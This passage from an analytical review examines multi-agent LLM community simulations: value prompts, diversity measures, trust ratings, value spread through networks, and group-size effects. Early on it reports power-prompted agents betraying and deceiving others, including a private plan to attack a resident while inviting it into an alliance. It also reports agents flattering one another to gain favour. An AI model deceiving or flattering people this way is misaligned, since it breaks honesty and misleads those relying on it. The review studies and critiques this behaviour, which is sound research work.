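Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label seven kinds of resident behaviour in the simulation logs, three days at a time. They then calculated how strongly the frequency of each behaviour correlated with each value condition.

Emphasising power correlated with both betrayal and deception at 0.87, while removing it correlated with them at −0.87 and −0.97 respectively. Emphasising benevolence correlated with sycophancy (flattery to gain someone's favour) at 0.79, and emphasising tradition correlated with cooperation at 0.93.

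A behaviour can remain rare even when its correlation with prevalence is high. If betrayals increased steadily from one to two in every hundred actions as prevalence rose, the correlation could be close to 1. With fewer data points, a correlation must be higher before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold is about 0.88 for a correlation that uses only the averages at the five prevalence levels, and about 0.51 for one that uses 15 separate simulations.

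GPT-5 could also read the residents' private notes, which make some of the deception clear. In one episode, a resident told to value power wrote privately that R0 was vulnerable and that attacking it would be profitable. It then invited R0 to join an attack on a third resident, but attacked R0 instead. The private plan contradicts the invitation, so this is stronger evidence of deception than the invitation alone.

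Zhang and colleagues' claim that such behaviour arises from the value alone is less certain. The instructions for writing messages invite residents to propose attacks and make threats, and tell them that the information they pass on "may be true or false". The examples include an invitation to a joint attack. All residents receive the same instructions, so these don't explain why deception increases with power. But they make deception an expected part of the game, and a power prompt might produce less of it in a setting that didn't mention false information.

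Surprisingly, emphasising power also had a correlation of 0.67 with cooperation. This is because GPT-5's instructions give joint attacks and alliances as examples of cooperation, so a group that agrees to rob and kill a neighbour counts as cooperative. Power may well increase this kind of cooperation without making residents more helpful to the community as a whole.

The link between benevolence and sycophancy may also depend on what counts as sycophancy. One resident, who was told to value benevolence and is short of cash, writes to another, "Your strength inspires me", before proposing a supportive alliance. This could be flattery or the friendly tone that a benevolence prompt encourages. Benevolent residents might also need favours more often if they have given away their own resources. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is correct.

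Zhang and colleagues manually checked 30 of the roughly 4,800 three-day excerpts from the 312 simulations and found no errors. This is reassuring, but the error rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, since a sample of 30 would then have a 4 per cent chance of containing no errors. Because each excerpt covers only three days, betrayals of older alliances are also harder to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5 may share biases with the agents' model, and they treat the labels as descriptions, not as proof of intentions.

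They also conclude that values affect language models differently from people, citing the links between tradition and cooperation and between benevolence and sycophancy. But the study included no human communities for comparison, and Schwartz's theory doesn't predict that traditional people cooperate less. People equally short of food and equally free to attack each other might behave similarly.

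### Changing the backbone model

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might follow the value prompts differently or recognise sooner that the community needs to merge its factories. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments on individual values and prevalence with Mistral Medium, a 2025 model. They report that the absolute results differed but the overall patterns were similar, including abrupt changes at some prevalence levels. They warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

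The results from two models from different companies agree, so the main effects are less likely to come from a peculiarity of GPT-4o. But both models received the same value prompts, description of mergers and rules for attacks, and we would expect an effect caused by any of these to appear with both.

In other simulations, the choice of model sometimes matters more than the agents' initial values. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, communities of smaller models collapsed early in a harsh environment whether their agents started out altruistic or selfish, while those run by DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than all the others. But in *The Energy Society*, where agents use up their own energy with every token they write, smaller models were unexpectedly resilient when resources were scarce.

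## Communities whose agents hold different values

A village where some residents care most about benevolence and others about power may work quite differently from a village with only one of these groups. In CIVA, Zhang and colleagues varied only the share of residents who received one value prompt, and the effect differed between values. A designer who wants a mixed community has to decide which value profiles to include, how many agents get each one, and whether an agent holds one value or several.

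### Calculating diversity

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, calculate a community's diversity from the distances between its agents' answers. If two agents give the answers *x* and *y*, and Δ*ₖ* is the largest possible difference on item *k*, their distance is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √(Σ(*xₖ* − *yₖ*)²) / √(ΣΔ*ₖ*²).

Pairwise diversity is the average distance between all pairs of agents. Structural diversity is the average of only the distances in the shortest network that connects all the agents, which has one link fewer than there are agents.

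Suppose three villagers have scores from 1 to 6 for benevolence and power: R1 has 6 and 2, R2 has 5 and 3, and R3 has 2 and 6. Scores can differ by at most 5 on each value, so each distance is divided by the largest possible distance, √50. R1 and R2 are √2/√50 = 0.2 apart, R2 and R3 are √18/√50 = 0.6 apart, and R1 and R3 are √32/√50 = 0.8 apart. Pairwise diversity is the mean of these distances, (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53. The shortest network connecting all three villagers links R1 to R2 and R2 to R3, so structural diversity is the mean length of those two links, (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4.

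If R2 instead scores 4 on both values, the distances are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the two measures are again 0.53 and 0.4. So neither measure can distinguish a village with two allies and an outsider from one with a moderate halfway between two extremes. The difference could matter a lot if the villagers vote, so a designer should publish the profiles along with the diversity score.

### A community that writes its own rules

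Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, gave agents values through stories. They generated 84 ethical dilemmas, and a person labelled each one with the Schwartz values it involves. A language model wrote narratives that reflect those values, and a second model removed any that were illogical or hard to believe. The agents then reflected on the narratives and described the values in them. Some agents had one value, while others had two that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as achievement and power.

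All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, in communities of 4, 10 or 30. In some communities all agents shared one of the four higher-order values, in others the values were balanced, and in the control communities none had an assigned value. For 25 rounds, agents invited each other to one-to-one conversations on any topic. Each agent then proposed two rules for a constitution and could comment on the other proposals, but there was no vote.

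Every five rounds, a short survey tested whether the agents' values had changed, for instance by making them choose between two principles. Huang and colleagues conclude that diversity makes values more stable, but they publish no figures from this survey, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

They judged creativity from the conversations and the proposed rules. In the control communities, nearly 90 per cent of the rules were what they call Rousseauian, which rely on consensus and social harmony. In communities with assigned values, 80.3 per cent were Rousseauian and 15.7 per cent were Lockean, which concern individual rights and fair procedures. Agents who valued power or security were more likely than others to propose Hobbesian rules, which emphasise hierarchy and order. In the largest communities, 30 agents write 60 rules, so the gap of nearly ten percentage points in Rousseauian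 rules amounts to about six rules.

The control agents had no assigned values, so this comparison shows the effect of having values rather than of having different ones. Communities with a single shared orientation are a better comparison. Huang and colleagues report that balanced communities scored higher than single-orientation ones on an index that combines depth of conversation, quality of the rules and resilience. However, they don't give the scores or explain how they rated depth and quality. Agents with values often discussed topics such as blockchain voting, and a rater could mistake technical vocabulary for depth.

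The point at which more diversity stops helping is also unclear. Huang and colleagues found a larger gain from 4 to 10 agents than from 10 to 30, and say that the benefits level off beyond about 30. But 30 was the largest size they tested, and a larger community isn't necessarily more diverse. They also say in their abstract that extreme diversity causes instability, but the fully balanced communities did best in their results.

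### Agents that are more alike than the countries they represent

Xu and colleagues assigned each agent a country instead of a set of values, and told it to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey according to that country's typical values. The main experiment used 18 backbone models and five agents, from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. For comparison, the researchers calculated the diversity of the most common human answers in the same five countries. The table gives the results for the human answers and some of the models on a scale from 0 to 100.

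| Source of the answers | Pairwise diversity | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44.07 | 39.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.12 | 29.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.43 | 25.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 | 22.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.06 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.44 | 16.19 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most diverse of the 18 models, but it was still about eight points below the human figure. Some of the models' diversity was due to chance. When Xu and colleagues assigned all five agents to China, pairwise diversity was still between 4.57 and 15.21 for the nine models they tested. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

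The human figure has a weakness too, because it uses only each country's most common answer. As with the predicted survey waves, this can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones, and it leaves out differences between people within each country.

Xu and colleagues define alignment as 100 minus the average distance between an agent's answers and the most common answers in its country. Across the 18 systems, the correlation between alignment and diversity was −0.12. Grok 3, for example, was well aligned but had a diversity of only 25.18. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more diverse but less well aligned. With so few systems, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

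The two measures also can't be independent when alignment is very high. Because the distances obey the triangle inequality, agents that answer every question must satisfy

|diversity of agents − diversity of people| ≤ 2 × (100 − alignment).

An alignment of 70 allows any level of diversity, but an alignment of 95 requires diversity to be within ten points of the human figure, or between about 34 and 54. A separate test of diversity is therefore most useful for systems that represent their countries only moderately well.

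Using different backbone models for different countries narrowed the gap. With five countries and 18 models, there are 18⁵ (about 1.89 million) possible combinations. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher than the best single model, which would still leave it about six points below the human figure. Another combination scored 3.18 points higher in diversity and 1.21 points higher in alignment than a comparable single model. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the best of so many combinations will tend to include answers that were unusually favourable by chance.

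Choosing other countries didn't close the gap. Xu and colleagues tried all 11,628 sets of five countries drawn from 19 with three recent models, and the most diverse sets scored only 29.2 to 35.5. The gap relative to people also widened as they added agents.

They then let the agents see one another's answers to a question before answering it again. One round of this reduced diversity in every system tested, by an average of 1.27 points, while alignment usually rose slightly. Four more rounds didn't restore the lost diversity in any of the six systems they followed. The agents may have moved towards consensus, but seeing four other answers may also have made their own answers less random. Repeating the test with five agents from the same country would show how much diversity falls when the agents have no cultural differences.

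### Votes on a public budget

Xu and colleagues tested whether diversity affects decisions by having five agents vote on 13 public projects, including a religious heritage festival, a network of safety cameras and support for immigrants. Each agent chose four projects, and the researchers repeated the vote 20 times, for a total of 400 votes per community. They compared communities from the most and least diverse sets of countries for Claude Opus 4.7. The less diverse community concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the more diverse one supported a much wider range. GPT-5.4 and a small Gemini model showed the same pattern.

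The two communities also represented different countries, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If one of them included a country that the model associates with religious festivals, that alone could widen the range of projects. A wider range isn't necessarily better either, since a community that spreads a small budget over many projects may not finish any of them.

### Whether the two studies conflict

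The two studies mostly measure different things. Huang and colleagues assigned agents different values and examined the conversations and rules that followed, while Xu and colleagues measured how much the agents' answers differed. A community can benefit from differences between its agents and still lose some of those differences as the agents interact.

The findings on stability are harder to reconcile. If agents in a diverse community keep their values, their diversity should remain roughly constant, yet Xu and colleagues found that it fell. The difference in settings may explain this. In the survey experiment, agents saw everyone's answer to the question they were about to answer and were told they could consider those answers. In the conversations, agents spoke to one partner at a time about any topic, which puts less direct pressure on a particular answer. Huang and colleagues could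 test this explanation by comparing the distances between their agents' profiles before and after the 25 rounds.

If interaction does make agents more alike, designers may want to limit how closely the agents coordinate. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito argue that agents should exchange information but make their own decisions, because a group that retains some diversity can explore new strategies and cope better with shocks.

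### Trust between agents with similar values

In Huang and colleagues' simulated communities, agents with one value each formed tight clusters of conversation partners. The researchers attribute this to shared values, although one cluster combined hedonism and conservation, which lie far apart on Schwartz's circle. Agents with two values formed more links between clusters.

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, tested the effect of similar values more directly, using pairs of agents. They first compared ways of writing the value prompt. They converted PVQ answers to a scale from 0 to 1, then scored each way by subtracting the average for all other portraits from the average for portraits of the assigned value.

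Gemini 1.5 Flash did best in both languages when the prompt addressed it as "you" and defined the value, scoring 0.82 in English and 0.70 in Japanese. Leaving out the definition lowered these scores to 0.73 and 0.62. A third-person prompt, which described someone else's answers, lowered the Japanese score to 0.48 with a definition and 0.34 without one. But GPT-4o usually did slightly better with the third-person prompt. The models also often refused to answer. For the ten basic values, 8 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt produced no score in English, and 14 produced none in Japanese.

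Sakamoto and colleagues then paired the ten values in all 55 possible ways, including ten pairs with identical values. The agents in each pair talked for ten turns about either their hobbies or what mattered most in a house they would share. Afterwards, they rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated each conversation ten times. The table shows average trust.

| Values of the two agents | English: house | English: hobbies | Japanese: house | Japanese: hobbies |
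|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Same higher-order value | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| Neither similar nor opposed | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Opposed | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

Agents also rated how close they felt by choosing one of seven pictures of overlapping circles. In English conversations about hobbies, average closeness was 5.85 for agents with identical values and 2.31 for agents with opposed values. In Japanese, the averages were 5.93 and 5.59.

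Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the higher and more uniform Japanese ratings reflect a culture that emphasises harmony. A simpler explanation for the smaller differences is that the value prompts worked less well in Japanese, so that two agents assigned opposite values sounded more alike than the same pair did in English. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could have agents rate the same translated conversations in each language.

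The English results are clearer, but similarity may not be the only cause. Each agent rated its partner while following its own value prompt, so an agent told to value benevolence may be more trusting of everyone. The researchers found higher trust among agents with self-transcendence or conservation values. Agents with identical prompts may also use similar phrases, which the model could treat as a sign of agreement. A third agent without a value prompt could rate the same conversations, and the researchers could compare pairs after adjusting for each value's general effect on trust.

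The ratings also don't show whether the agents would rely on each other. In R1's village, a more direct measure would be how much food R1 lends a neighbour who could fail to return it.

### How a changed value spreads

One agent's values can also affect agents that never interact with it. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) changed the values that some agents expressed and followed the effect through a network. They used ten yes-or-no questions for each of the 56 items in the Schwartz Value Survey, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 10, as in ValueBench.

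Their first measure, *β*-susceptibility, describes a single agent. The agent sees answers from five others and gives an updated answer of its own. The researchers vary how strongly the five answers support the value and fit the line

*y* = *β* × (average score of the five answers) + *c*,

where *y* is the agent's own score and *c* is a constant. If one of the five answers rises from 0 to 10, the average rises by 2, so an agent with a *β* of 0.5 moves by 1 point.

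The second measure, system susceptibility, describes the whole network. It divides the change in the final agents' scores by the change the researchers intended at the source. If they try to raise one agent's score from 4 to 10 and the only final agent's score rises from 5 to 5.6, system susceptibility is 0.6/6 = 0.1.

With Qwen3-8B, average *β* was 0.45 for self-transcendence values and 0.61 or 0.62 for each of the other three higher-order values. Liu and colleagues suggest that widely shared social values are more resistant to influence. Hedonism does not fit this explanation well, because its *β* of 0.42 was as low as universalism's.

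The direction of the attempted change may also matter. The researchers pushed agents with a starting score below 6 towards 10, and all others towards 0. Models usually endorse benevolence already, so its low *β* probably shows that they resist arguments against kindness. It is weak evidence of whether they would resist a push in the other direction.

Average *β* varied widely with the backbone model, from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. Telling Qwen3-8B to give more weight to the views of others generally raised its *β*. Instructions may also have limited drift in the agents built from World Values Survey respondents.

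Small differences in *β* can have large effects in a long chain. If each layer of agents sees only the previous one and has the same *β*, a change shrinks to *β*³ of its original size after three steps. With a *β* of 0.98, 94 per cent of the change remains, compared with 21 per cent for 0.59 and 2 per cent for 0.28. Liu and colleagues tested values with these three levels of *β* in a layered network and found the expected order, with the most susceptible value changing for the longest time.

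The shape of the network also affected how far changes spread. They spread further from central agents and from agents that could reach more of the final ones, and less when the changed agent also received answers from many unchanged agents. But a simple formula based on *β*, reach and the number of incoming links explained only 12 per cent of the variation in system susceptibility. In a quarter of 60 tests, at least one final agent moved by more than 30 per cent of the intended change, a large local effect that did not show in the averages.

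Liu and colleagues also tried a more practical task, in which a planner outlined an essay, a drafter wrote it and a reviser polished it. They told only the planner to value detachment from worldly concerns. Support for detachment in the final essay rose from 3.00 to 6.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. This shows that a value in the planner's prompt can determine the finished text, but not that the other two agents adopted that value. A drafter that simply followed the outline would produce the same result whatever its own values.

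To check whether agents were just responding to confident language, the researchers had the other agents express strong opinions without promoting the value. Across ten values, the target agent's score varied by 1.94 points, compared with 6.12 when the answers promoted or rejected the value. About 68 per cent of the change therefore came from what the answers said about the value rather than their tone. However, an agent might copy any answer it sees. Running the same test on questions unrelated to values, such as which of two equally good paths to take, would show how much of the 68 per cent is ordinary copying.

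### Group size without any assigned values

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the number of agents can change the outcome even when nobody assigns them values. In each round of their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers the last five rounds it played. All agents in a group use the same model, and the game continues until nearly all of them use the same word or it reaches a time limit.

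A single GPT-4o agent had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African". The table shows how often groups of such agents settled on "African".

| Number of agents | Share of groups that chose "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

A few chance choices early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they mostly cancel out, and a slight tendency in how the model responds to past games determines the result. The group can reverse the model's initial preference. A single Llama 3.1 70B agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

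This is a serious alternative explanation for differences between communities of different sizes, but it is less relevant when the sizes match, as with the balanced and uniform communities of 30. Unlike free conversation, the game also rewards agreement, though Flint and colleagues found similar effects of size when agents briefly explained their choices.

A larger community can also look more creative just because it proposes more rules. Suppose each rule has a 10 per cent chance of containing an unusual idea. A community of four that proposes eight rules has a 57 per cent chance of producing at least one such idea (1 − 0.9⁸). A community of 30 that proposes 60 rules has a 99.8 per cent chance, even if its agents never speak to one another.

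### Separating values from the alternatives

To test whether diverse values matter, a designer should hold constant the number of agents, the backbone model, the rules and the prompt length, and change only the distribution of values. The basic comparison is between a mixed village and several uniform villages, one for each value in the mixture. Further controls can test particular alternative explanations.

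| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The shared backbone model | Repeat the comparison with several models; in mixed-model villages, rotate which model gets which value |
| The wording of the prompts | Use several descriptions of each value, and give other villages equally varied prompts about something unrelated, such as hobbies |
| The number of agents | Repeat the comparison at several sizes with the same proportions of each value |
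| A larger number of proposals | Compare the same number of proposals from each village |
| Random differences between answers | Measure diversity in villages where all agents have the same profile |

The designer also needs to know whether the agents influenced one another. One way to check is to collect rules from agents that have the same mixture of values but have never interacted. If their rules are as varied as the community's, the conversations did not make the rules more varied.

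A mixed village can do better than one of the uniform villages without benefiting from diversity. Suppose that, on average, 20 residents survive in a village where everyone values benevolence and 8 survive where everyone values power. If the two groups did not affect each other, we would expect about 14 survivors in a village with equal numbers of each. That is more than in the power village, but only because half of the residents value benevolence. If 18 survived, the two groups would be doing better together than their separate results predict, and the daily records of gifts, trades and attacks could help explain why.
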